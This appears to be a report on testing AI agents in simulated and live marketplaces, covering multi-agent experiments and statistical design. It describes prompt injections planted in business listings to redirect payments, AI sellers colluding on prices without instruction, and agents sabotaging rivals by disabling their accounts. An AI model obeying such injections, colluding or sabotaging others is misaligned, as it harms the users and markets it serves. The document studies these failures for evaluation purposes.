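The organisers based the co-players' strategies on common patterns of human behaviour: naive altruism, stubbornness, and cooperating if others do. A few scenarios had uncooperative co-players, to catch agents that were friendly to everyone. The best entries then played each other, which brought in behaviour the organisers had not designed. But the organisers ran the submitted code themselves, so the entries were more like fixed copies than live external agents.

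The average score was 0.426 on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. This avoids the *Coins* problem, because no badly behaved agent sets the bottom of the scale. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills it seemed to need. Labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in the average agent's expected score.

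These numbers are poor evidence about language models in general. Gemma 2 was small even in 2024, and it sometimes produced no meaningful output. Several entrants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been overfitted to those scenarios.

That drop is the most useful result for anyone building a simulated population. If the furniture maker's engineers keep adjusting the buying agent until it does well against the same 100 sellers, its final score will probably be too high. They could instead adjust it against 70 sellers while someone else keeps the other 30 hidden until the final test.

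### Magentic Marketplace

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to the packaging test. Language-model agents acting for customers search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The businesses are Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

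A customer asks for certain items and features, such as a plate of flautas and outdoor seating, and an order that lacks any of them is worthless. The customer's gain is

U = V × F − P,

where V is the value of a suitable order, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. If that average is $10, a suitable meal for $9 yields a gain of $11, and an unsuitable one for $9 yields a loss of $9.

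When the marketplace supplied the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total gain possible. All the models did worse with an ordinary keyword search, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from three results to 100 in the larger restaurant market cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

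The customers' agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received. They accepted it in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and market, and almost never took the third. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

In another experiment, some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. One version invented awards, one invented happy customers and one warned of food poisoning at competitors. Two others used *prompt injection*, text disguised as an instruction to the customer's agent, such as an "emergency system override" forbidding contact with other restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often sent every payment to the manipulative business, and the milder tactics also had some effect.

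Magentic Marketplace is a closed simulation. Microsoft's researchers controlled every agent and generated all the menus, prices and customers. No agent learned from earlier sales, so no restaurant could discover that quick replies win orders and start sending hasty offers. The experiments are good evidence that the 2025 models tested had these weaknesses, but they can't show how often real businesses would exploit them.

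The design is more useful to the furniture maker than the scores. Bansal and colleagues tested whether position in the search results matters by using three identical businesses and varying only their order. A company could not run this test with real vendors because it could not find three identical ones. The platform also lets simple rule-based agents trade alongside language-model ones, so the furniture maker could mix the two.

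### Groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments on groups of three to 80 agents. These are closed simulations too, since Anthropic's team set up every agent. The language-model agents were all versions of Claude, and Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more because they will have different histories and underlying models.

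In a pricing experiment, three to eight sellers had the same wholesale costs, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The furniture maker's 100 simulated sellers could also start colluding without anyone telling them to, and the buyer would then face a cartel in a market the company believed was competitive.

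Some failures depended on group size. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game together. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of contributions that made it into the finished code fell steeply as the groups grew. Newer models did better, though most did so by rarely editing each other's files.

Another experiment gave three agents incompatible orders. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, agents sabotaged their rivals, for example by disabling their accounts. Each model had 120 four-hour runs. The agents reached a truce in 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5, while in most of the runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or did not end.

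It is hard to compare a group fairly with separate individuals. A team of 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 security flaws in open-source software, while agents working independently found 21. But the team used about four times as much text, and roughly half the flaws it found were in parts of the code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

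### Scripts, training, personas and small models

The furniture maker can build its sellers in four main ways. It can script them with fixed rules or train them, as in Melting Pot. It can also write a *persona* for each seller, which is a prompt that gives a large language model a role and goals. The fourth way is *distillation*, in which engineers train a small language model to imitate a large one.

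| Type of seller | Cost | Diversity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Engineers' time, then almost nothing | Whatever the engineers thought of | Very high |
| Trained | High at first, low per run | Depends on the rewards the designers choose | High, except in situations unlike training |
| Persona | Low at first, high per message | Wide in style, often narrow in decisions | Can drift in long runs or change with the provider's model |
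| Distilled | Moderate at first, low per message | Probably less than the large model's | Fixed between runs, but may fail in unusual situations |

The cost per message matters because simulated sellers send so many messages. If 100 sellers send 20 messages each in a run, a thousand runs require two million messages. At one cent per message, personas would cost $20,000, and a distilled model at a twentieth of the price would cost $1,000. The company could also keep the distilled model on its own machines, where no provider can change it. But it has probably learned the large model's common behaviour better than its rare behaviour, and rare behaviour is one of the main reasons for using simulated sellers.

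Personas are the obvious choice for ordinary haggling because they can respond to anything the buyer writes, but it is easy to overestimate how much they vary. In Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a game independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. Several agents that were asked to write a short story on any subject chose the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". These agents had identical prompts, so personas should vary more, but they would still share their model's tendencies.

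A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If n sellers share habits, so that their results have an average correlation r, then they provide about as much information about sellers in general as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent sellers. With 100 sellers and a correlation of 0.3, the answer is 3.3, and adding more sellers of the same kind barely raises it. If the company instead runs 20 sellers on each of five models, and the models share no habits with each other, the answer is about 15. Real language models do share some habits, so the true figure would be lower, but using several models is still a cheap improvement.

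The company can check its personas before the test by running every seller through the same situation 20 times. If two runs of one seller differ as much as runs of two different sellers, the personas have little effect on the sellers' behavior.

### The fraudster who turned honest

Seller 41, who takes deposits and never delivers, raises a different problem, because language models can be hard to keep hostile over many rounds. In one experiment, ten agents decided together how to invest shared resources over 30 rounds, and some had instructions to waste the resources while appearing reasonable. The saboteurs drifted towards cooperation, and the group's decisions broke down only when saboteurs made up a very large share of the group. This could mean that voting protects a group well or that the saboteurs had stopped trying.

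A simulated fraudster that drifts from its role makes the buying agent look safer than it is. Suppose seller 41 attempts its fraud in 30 of 100 runs, and the buyer pays the deposit in half of those. The company records 15 losses in 100 runs, although the buyer falls for half of the fraud attempts.

One solution is to let a script make the decisions and a language model write the messages. The script has seller 41 ask for a deposit by its fourth message and never ship the boxes, and the model makes the request sound plausible. This is the puppet from Melting Pot with a language model added. Anthropic used even simpler scripts to test gullibility. Four scripted scouts reported on matters that a Claude agent couldn't see, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. As that rate rose, Mythos 5's decisions stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. These results are easy to interpret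 because the script controlled how often the scout lied.

A scripted fraudster, however, can't invent a new fraud, so the company might use scripts to measure how the buyer handles known tricks and freer personas to look for unknown ones. In both cases it should check the logs to see whether the fraud took place, as Melting Pot's designers checked their bots.

### Testing properties instead

The Cooperative AI Foundation helped pay for the Concordia contest, but its *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* objects to relying on tests of this kind. It argues that cooperation in a staged game is weak evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world.

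One reason is that simple games are unlike real situations, while complicated ones make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Another is that language models react strongly to wording that doesn't affect the game's structure, and their training data probably includes discussions of the famous games. The foundation also argues that current agents are not very strategic. An agent that cooperates because it hasn't noticed how to profit from cheating may stop cooperating when it becomes more capable. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested.

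The foundation proposes measuring separate properties of agents, such as whether an agent keeps commitments that go against its own interests, how well it judges whom to trust, whether it can deceive, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would study how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and separately how strongly a given agent shows it. They could test a property with many different small tasks, so that a quirk of wording in one task would matter less.

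This is a strong objection to treating a score like Concordia's 0.426 as a measure of safety. Anthropic's pricing experiment weakens the point about strategy, because the agents worked out for themselves that a price war would hurt them all. Their behavior is hard to dismiss as incompetence, though it doesn't show how a more capable agent would behave.

The main reply is that some properties appear only when agents interact. A 2026 version of the argument, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, grants this and includes "interactive properties that only manifest in relation to other agents". In an example from Anthropic, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost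 every time. Groups running on most of the models tested did so in only 17% to 36% of cases, while Mythos 5 groups did so in about 85%.

Speaking up against a consensus is an individual property, and property testing can measure it by putting one agent among three scripted colleagues, but only if researchers know to look for it. Price matching is harder to reduce to an individual property, because each seller responds to how the others respond to it, and a scripted seller doesn't adapt.

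The two approaches can also be combined. The foundation accepts that simulations are useful for checking whether agents with known properties behave as predicted. The furniture maker could first run small tests of whether its buyer reveals its price limit, takes the first offer or believes sellers who claim invented awards. It could use the results to predict which of the 100 sellers will take advantage of the buyer, and then run the whole market. If the buyer loses money to sellers who were predicted to be harmless, the small tests have missed something.

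## What live external agents add

The clearest example of a complete hybrid testbed is Power TAC, a competition in which research teams enter trading programs in a simulated electricity market. The organisers supply the customers and power stations, and independent teams supply the traders. It is a useful starting point even though it was not designed for language-model agents.

### Trading competitions

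In the Power Trading Agent Competition (Power TAC), each team's program acts as an energy broker. It signs up simulated customers, some of whom use electricity and some of whom produce it, and must balance supply and demand. A game covers about 60 simulated days, and the broker with the highest bank balance at the end wins, according to *Bidding in Smart Grid PDAs* (2019), an analysis of the game's auctions.

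Brokers buy and sell electricity in a wholesale market, where they compete with each other and with the simulator's default traders. They can trade each hour's electricity in 24 auctions before delivery, entering as many bids as they like. *Multi-unit Double Auctions* (2022) explains that a broker learns the price and quantity after each auction, but not how much its rivals value the electricity. If a broker is still short after the last auction, it automatically buys the rest in a balancing market, usually at a higher price.

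Suppose a broker needs 100 megawatt-hours for tomorrow evening, and prices tend to fall in the last few auctions. Against the default traders, it can wait and buy all 100 at $38 each instead of $40, for a total of $3,800. But if three rival brokers also wait for the last auctions, it gets only 70 megawatt-hours at $45 each and pays a balancing price of $80 each for the other 30, for a total of $5,550. Whether waiting is a good policy depends on how the other teams' brokers bid, which no team can learn from its own simulations.

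The series began in the summer of 2000 with a contest in which agents bid for related goods in different kinds of auction. *ATTac-2000* (2011), an account of the winning agent, describes practice games and a preliminary round before the finals. Developers watched each other's agents and changed their own in response, "in a sort of escalating arms race". The account also reports controlled experiments on the parts of the agent that adapted to its opponents. The contest showed that the agent could beat that year's field, but the experiments were better suited to showing which parts helped.

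A well-known example of a strategy that the organisers had not designed comes from TAC SCM, a supply chain management game that preceded Power TAC. Each agent ran a computer manufacturer that bought parts from simulated suppliers and sold finished machines to simulated customers. In the 2003 tournament, suppliers charged less when they had more free capacity, so parts were cheapest on the first day, before anyone had ordered. Entrants noticed, and their agents began placing enormous first-day orders, which threatened to make the game unprofitable for everyone.

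Michael Wellman's team at the University of Michigan then responded by having its agent, Deep Maize, send suppliers a request on the first day so large that it tied up their capacity and blocked its rivals' big orders. The team's later analysis found that this raised profits across the field, including those of the blocked agents. The entrants came up with both the rush to exploit the organisers' pricing rule and the defence against it.

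This is good evidence that outside teams find things designers miss. But the teams had largely found a flaw in the simulated suppliers. Real suppliers would probably have raised their prices as soon as the first huge order arrived. The organisers revised the rules for later tournaments. The same could happen in the furniture maker's test. If the mock marketplace lists the quickest sellers first, vendor B's agent may start sending hasty offers, and the company would learn more about its own marketplace than about B. Before reporting a surprising strategy as a finding, the company should check whether it would also work outside the test.

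Researchers have also used Power TAC's simulator in their own studies. *Multi-unit Double Auctions* uses the game to study bidding strategies based on reinforcement learning. *A Novel Multiagent Flexibility Aggregation Framework* (2023) adds a new kind of participant, the aggregator, and leaves the simulator's models of markets and of small energy producers and consumers unchanged. The simulator is easy to reuse in this way, but a study that runs it without other teams' brokers is a closed simulation.

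### Real goods, one company's agents

Anthropic has run two markets in which language-model agents traded real belongings. *Project Deal* (2026) describes the first, a week-long market in December 2025 for 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each volunteer about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. A program then called on agents at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal, and the agents could not consult the volunteers they represented.

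Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people later met to hand over the goods. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four.

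The mixed markets let Anthropic estimate what a stronger model is worth to its owner. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
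| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price differences are large relative to the median price of $12. They come from comparing sales of the same item in different markets. In one case, the same buyer bought a broken folding bike from the same seller for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates are less certain than the estimate for the number of deals because Anthropic assigned the models at random but could not assign the deals. It acknowledges that the price effects may be overstated if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades.

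Owners with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. They also rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. The furniture maker therefore shouldn't judge its buying agent by whether the purchasing department likes the contracts.

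Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of selling or on prices, after adjusting for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. But the experiment had only 69 people, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Project Deal is only partly a hybrid testbed. The people and the goods were real, but Anthropic ran every agent, chose every model and wrote the software around them. That control let Anthropic run four copies of one market, which would be impossible with other companies' agents. Claude was also on both sides of every deal, so the experiment can't show how Claude would do against another company's agent.

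The owners contributed behaviour that Anthropic had not designed and that an engineer writing personas for simulated sellers would be unlikely to think of. One asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy, and it did so throughout. Another told hers to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. A third owner's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

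An agent's behaviour depends on both the company that builds it and the people who instruct it. Project Deal used instructions from real people but did not include agents from a variety of builders. Its participants were also an unusual group, since they were colleagues who had volunteered. One wanted his agent to be nice because he would be trading with coworkers.

### Running the same market again

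Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books and made deals with other people's agents on open trading floors. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's guess.

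The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent put about 27 of them in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent choosing between two books for its owner would still choose the wrong one about four times in ten.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the agents' models and instructions. The owners and the books stayed the same, so the reruns could separate the effect of the model from that of the instructions. The model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. This result agrees with Project Deal but doesn't independently confirm it, because the company, the family of models and the kind of participant were the same.

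Test designers can learn more from another finding, that the agents traded well and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their owners. The furniture maker could easily confuse poor trading with missing information. If its buying agent keeps choosing cheap vendors who deliver late, the agent may be bad at negotiating, or perhaps nobody told it that a late delivery stops the production line. The company could find out which by rerunning the simulated market with that fact added to the agent's instructions.

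Reruns can't replace additional participants, however. Suppose that the benefit of a better model varies between people with a standard deviation of $4, and that one person's result varies between runs with a standard deviation of $6. If the results of different people are independent, the standard error of the average over n people and R runs is

√(4²/n + 6²/(n × R)).

With 50 people, one run gives a standard error of $1.02, and 30 runs reduce it to $0.59. More runs cannot bring it below $0.57, because they all use the same 50 people. People trading in one market also affect each other's results, so the real error may be larger.

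With live external agents, even the gain from extra runs is hard to get, because vendor B's agent may remember the earlier ones.

### Waiting for Apple

A live counterparty doesn't have to be an AI agent. In the App Store experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, the agent under test had to deal with Apple's review process, which the experimenters couldn't control or speed up. Building and submitting the app took the agent about 45 minutes and cost $25. Apple's decision came ten days later, and the agent spent about $975 checking for it while it waited.

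During the wait, the agent started handing status checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes without being asked, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. A simulated reviewer that replied at once would have given it no reason to do this. An experimenter could program a ten-day delay, but only after realising that the delay mattered.

Kapoor and colleagues argue for real-world tests, which they call *open-world evaluations*, partly because ordinary benchmark scores can be too high or too low. A score may be too high because any task precise enough for automatic grading is also precise enough for developers to optimise for. It may be too low because something irrelevant stopped the agent, such as a limit on how many requests it could send. In an open-world evaluation, a person can remove such an obstacle and let the agent carry on, provided that the experimenters record the intervention.

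The App Store agent needed five such interventions. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four to Apple's rules or to the infrastructure, including a crash of the software that ran the agent. They say that classing the crash as an infrastructure failure was a judgement call. A crash matters to someone deciding whether to use that software, whoever is to blame.

A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that completes the task only 5% of the time will still succeed in one out of 20 first attempts. Kapoor and colleagues accept this because they mainly want early warning of what agents can do under favourable conditions, and one success may be enough for that. But the furniture maker wants to know what its buyer will usually do, and it can't learn that from one good contract with vendor B.

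The live test succeeded, but Apple's reviewers raised no substantial objections, so it couldn't show the most interesting part of the interaction, which is how the agent would argue with them or respond to a rejection. Review by a real institution made the test more realistic, but approval was a crude measure of quality, since the reviewers approved an app with a sound switch that did nothing.

Kapoor and colleagues published the full logs, so other researchers can look for behaviour that the team overlooked. But a later agent with internet access may find a published account of the test and follow it, so a better result need not mean that the agent is more capable.

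### The Scaling Trust Arena

ARIA, one of the funders of the 2026 call, is planning a testbed that would combine several of these elements. Its *Scaling Trust* describes an arena in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will act as *red teams* and earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses.

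The arena has not opened. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), which sought a partner to build it, scheduled a public launch for October 2026. ARIA now expects it to go live in early 2027 and has released an initial specification. The March document also suggested starting with a digital arena and adding physical equipment later, whereas ARIA now describes a physical space. Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on the office shop, is one of the builders.

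The March document gives the most detail on how the contests might work. Each agent in a session would receive a task and a set of security rules, such as not revealing certain data. Ordinary entrants would try to complete the task without breaking the rules, while red teams would only try to make other agents break them. ARIA proposed scoring usefulness and security separately, because an agent that never talks to anyone leaks nothing but is useless. For example, a buying agent could keep its price limit secret by refusing to negotiate.

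Anyone in the world could enter, and ARIA did not plan to host the agents or require a particular design. An entrant could therefore run its agent on its own servers, which would make it a live external agent. ARIA also planned to enter a basic agent and a basic red team of its own, which could serve as a fixed reference if they stay unchanged. If a buying agent's security score fell from one quarter to the next against the outside red teams but stayed the same against ARIA's, the outside attackers would probably have improved.

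ARIA tentatively set aside £250,000 a quarter in prizes, plus £1 million for each season. This should attract skilled attackers, but their success rate doesn't measure how often the company will lose money in real use. If red teams make the buyer reveal its price limit in 20% of attempts, the weakness is serious. But if one real seller in 200 tries the same attack with the same skill, the buyer will reveal its limit in 0.1% of negotiations. Real fraudsters may be less skilled than the red teams, or they may try more often once they find out that the attack works.

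### Who takes part

Live external participants are rarely a random sample of the agents the tested agent will meet in deployment. How they differ depends largely on why they joined.

People who volunteer tend to be curious about the technology and forgiving of its mistakes. In Project Deal, the volunteers also had $100 to spend and colleagues to trade with, and Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive. A test with volunteers can show that agents are able to make sensible deals for real people, but it is a poor guide to how the agents will behave when somebody wants to cheat them.

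Competitors help show how badly things can go because they look hard for any weakness that wins points. But they optimise for the score in the rules, whereas a business has other things to protect. For example, a packaging vendor hopes to sell boxes to the same customer next year, while a Power TAC broker's bank balance doesn't matter to it after the last simulated day. The AgentBeats entrants, who built agents for selected tests, were also competitors in this sense.

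Commercial agents such as the vendors' are closest to what the furniture maker needs, since real customers already use them. But their owners have to agree to take part. A vendor may refuse if its agent makes embarrassing mistakes or uses pressure tactics that the vendor doesn't want recorded. A vendor that agrees may connect the newest version of its agent, or have an employee watch the conversations.

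Refusals to take part can distort a result. The patient bargaining policy saved an average of 5% against the three vendors. Suppose the company had originally invited 20 vendors, ten with agents that concede easily and ten with tough agents, and that the policy saves 7% against the easy agents and 1% against the tough ones. The average across all 20 is 4%. If only two of the easy vendors and one of the tough ones agree to take part, the company gets (7 + 7 + 1)/3 = 5%, and it will keep getting about 5% however many negotiations it runs with those three.

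In general, the expected error is approximately

Cov(q, Y) / average of q,

where q is each vendor's probability of taking part, Y is the result against that vendor, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when vendors who give better results are also more likely to join. Here q is 0.2 for the easy vendors and 0.1 for the tough ones. The covariance is 0.15 percentage points and the average of q is 0.15, so the error is one percentage point. There is no error if willingness to take part is unrelated to the result, even when most vendors refuse. There is also none if the company will only ever buy from these three vendors.

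The company can't calculate the covariance without knowing how the missing vendors would have behaved, but it can estimate how much they might matter. If it is confident that savings against each of the other 17 vendors would be between 0% and 7%, the average over all 20 must be between 0.75% and 6.7%. The company could narrow this uncomfortably wide range by making small ordinary purchases from some of the vendors that refused, if their terms allow an AI agent to do so, or by paying a few of them to join.

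If the company also recruits red teams, it should report their results separately from the vendors'.

### When an operator changes its agent

Besides making routine updates, an operator may change its agent in response to what it saw in the test, as entrants in the 2000 trading competition did between rounds. Forbidding such changes would let the furniture maker measure a stable opponent, but vendors will adapt in deployment too, and a buying policy that works only until they understand it may be of little use.

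One compromise, used in competitions, is to let entrants change their agents during practice and then submit a fixed version for the rounds that count. ARIA's proposal included a similar idea, an always-open arena with quarterly snapshots of the results. Vendor B could likewise agree to freeze its agent for a week, update it as it pleases, and then freeze it for another week. The company would get two clean measurements and could see how much B had adapted between them.

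If B won't agree to this, the company can still learn from how the results change over time. Suppose the buyer saves 5% in the first two weeks and 2% in the last two. The average of 3.5% describes neither period, so the company should report the decline and look for its cause. It could ask B to let it run the same buyer from a new customer account. If the new account saves 5%, B's agent is probably treating the old customer differently because of its history. If the new account also saves 2%, B may have changed its agent for everyone, or the price of cardboard may have risen.

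The cause may also be the company's own buyer agent, whose language model can change if it runs on a provider's servers. The company can check this by rerunning the first week's negotiations with the simulated sellers, whose models and instructions have not changed. If the buyer now saves less against them too, the company should look for a change in its own agent before blaming vendor B.

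## What a mixed experiment can show

In the opening example, the firm bargaining policy did better against the simulated sellers, but the patient policy did better with the three vendors. The furniture maker can't conclude that patience caused the better result with the vendors if an engineer tried the firm policy in March and the patient one in April, because cardboard may have become cheaper in between. A mixed experiment can rule out such explanations, but only if the company designs it to answer a particular causal question.

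### Changing one thing at a time

The usual remedy is for the coordinator to pick the buyer's policy at random before each negotiation. Any advantage one policy gets from easier scenarios or cheaper weeks is then due to chance, which the standard error takes into account. This lets the company estimate J(firm, s) − J(patient, s), the effect of changing the buyer's policy while the other agents keep theirs.

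With simulated sellers, the company can also run both policies in the same scenario, with the same seller instructions, models, stock and random seeds. Anthropic's reruns in Project Swap worked this way. The sellers' policies stay fixed, but their behaviour can still change. Seller 17 may give way to a firm buyer and hold out against a patient one, and that reaction is part of the policy's effect. Because the population is fixed, the conclusion applies only to these 100 sellers, so the comparison is worth repeating with a few other populations.

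The opening figures don't isolate the effect of using a live agent, because the vendors also differ from the invented sellers in stock and prices. To isolate it, the company can replace each vendor with its own model of that vendor and change nothing else. Suppose the firm policy saves 8% against the three models and 1% against the vendors, while the patient policy saves 6% and 5%. A company that relied on the models would choose the firm policy because it saves two percentage points more against them, but it saves four points less against the vendors. The choice would be wrong even though the models were off by only one point on the patient policy.

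The company can also vary the share of live agents. In a market with six sellers, three could be ordinary simulated sellers and the other three either live vendors or models of those vendors. If the buyer's savings fall by about the same amount each time a vendor replaces its model, the vendors are probably acting separately. If savings go from 8% to 7% to 6% and then drop to 2% when the third vendor joins, the vendors may be reacting to each other, for example by matching prices. The order of replacement should be random, since the third vendor may be the toughest. The number of sellers should stay at six, because adding vendors without removing their models would mix the effect of live agents with the effect of more competition.

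To find out why a live agent and its model produce different results, the company has to change one feature of the model and run the test again. For example, if vendor B's agent takes forty seconds to reply and the model takes one, the company can slow the model down to match. If the results then match too, the delay was probably the reason for the difference.

### When buyers affect each other

Randomising works as described only if the policy used in one negotiation does not affect the result of another. Statisticians call such an effect *interference*.

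Suppose 20 copies of the buying agent compete for a limited stock of boxes, and the coordinator randomly gives ten of them a faster version of the software. The fast buyers take the cheap boxes and pay 50 cents on average, while the slow ones pay 56 cents. If all 20 buyers were fast, they would share the same stock and pay 53 cents on average, the same as if all were slow, so giving everyone the fast version would save nothing. The six-cent difference is still the right answer for a company that will have the only fast buyers in the market. The choice of design therefore depends on the decision the company faces.

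Interference can be large in real marketplaces. According to *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021), earlier studies estimated that the resulting bias ranged from a third of the treatment effect to its full size. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) measured interference on Airbnb with two simultaneous experiments. One randomized a pricing change across individual listings, and the other randomized it across clusters of similar listings. By comparing the results, the study attributed 32.6% of the first experiment's estimate to interference. It treats this figure as a lower bound because guests can still choose between listings in different clusters.

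The surest remedy is to randomise whole markets. This is easy in simulation, because the company can run 200 separate copies of the marketplace and make every buyer fast in half of them and slow in the rest. But there is only one vendor B, and if its agent serves all 200 copies from the same stock and memory, the copies are no longer separate. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) found in a mathematical model that randomising clusters reduces the bias but does not fully remove it. In closely connected markets, randomising both buyers and sellers left less bias than randomising clusters.

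Platforms also use *switchback* tests, which turn a treatment on and off for the whole market over time. The furniture maker runs a similar test when it alternates between its firm and patient policies. Alternating protects the comparison against updates by vendor B, but one policy can affect the results of the other. If the firm buyer walks out on Monday, B's agent may be tougher on the patient buyer on Tuesday. Longer blocks reduce this carry-over but give B more time to update its agent before the next switch. New customer accounts also help, unless B's agent learns from all its customers.

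Randomising whole markets requires more negotiations to get the same amount of information, because the market rather than the negotiation becomes the unit of evidence. Suppose the company holds 1,000 negotiations in ten markets of 100, and results within a market have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula used earlier for simulated sellers, the 1,000 negotiations provide about as much information as 92 independent ones.

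### Joining many simulated runs to a few live ones

The furniture maker can run thousands of simulated negotiations but perhaps only 50 live ones. The live runs measure what the company wants to know, but the small sample makes the estimate noisy. The simulated runs give a precise estimate of something slightly different. Paired runs let the company combine the two estimates.

Suppose the result is the number of dollars saved on a trial order of 1,000 boxes. The company draws 50 scenarios at random from the kind of orders it expects to place, and runs each one with a vendor's live agent and again with that vendor's counterparty model. It then runs 5,000 further scenarios from the same source with the models only. Let

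- L = the average live result in the paired runs,
- P = the average simulated result in the same paired runs,
- S = the average result in the further simulated runs.

The combined estimate is

S + (L − P).

The second term corrects the simulated average for the models' average error. If the further runs save $46 on average, and the paired runs save $38 with the vendors and $44 with the models, the estimate is 46 + (38 − 44) = $40. This is higher than the live average of $38 because the 50 paired scenarios were apparently a little harder than usual. Runs with the models saved only $44 in those scenarios, compared with $46 in the further runs.

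The estimate is right on average, however biased the models are. S and P come from the same kind of scenarios, so their expected values are equal and cancel out, leaving the expected value of L. The models can therefore be $10 too generous every time without affecting the estimate. But their results need to vary with the vendors' results, so that an order that is hard with vendor B is also hard with B's model. This method measures a counterparty model's average error directly, rather than bounding how badly the model could mislead.

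The correlation ρ between the live and simulated results of a pair measures how well the models follow the vendors. Write σ_L and σ_S for the standard deviations of live and simulated results, n for the number of pairs and N for the number of further runs. The difference within a pair has variance σ_L² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Lσ_S, so the standard error of the estimate is

√(σ_S²/N + (σ_L² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Lσ_S)/n).

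Suppose both standard deviations are $20. The 50 live runs alone have a standard error of 20/√50, or $2.83. With a correlation of 0.8, the combined estimate has a standard error of √(400/5,000 + 160/50), or about $1.81. The company would need 122 live runs to match that without the simulation.

More simulated runs would barely help. Even a million would only reduce the standard error to $1.79, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. Extra live runs or better models would help more.

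If the correlation is only 0.3, the variance within a pair rises from 160 to 560 and the standard error becomes about $3.36, which is worse than ignoring the simulation. With equal standard deviations, the method breaks even at a correlation of just over 0.5, below which subtracting the simulated result adds more noise than it removes.

### Giving a poor simulator less weight

The repair is to multiply the simulated part by a weight λ:

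L + λ(S − P).

A weight of 1 gives the estimate above, and a weight of 0 uses the live runs alone. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate right on average, because S − P has an expected value of zero. The weight that minimises the standard error is

λ = ρ × (σ_L/σ_S) × N/(N + n).

With the same 50 pairs and 5,000 further runs, it has the following effect.

| Correlation | Live runs alone | Weight of 1 | Best weight | Standard error with best weight |
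|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $2.83 | $1.81 | 0.79 | $1.71 |
| 0.5 | $2.83 | $2.84 | 0.50 | $2.45 |
| 0.3 | $2.83 | $3.36 | 0.30 | $2.70 |
| 0 | $2.83 | $4.01 | 0 | $2.83 |

With the best weight, a poor simulator does no harm but adds little. At a correlation of 0.3, all 5,000 simulated runs help about as much as five extra live runs.

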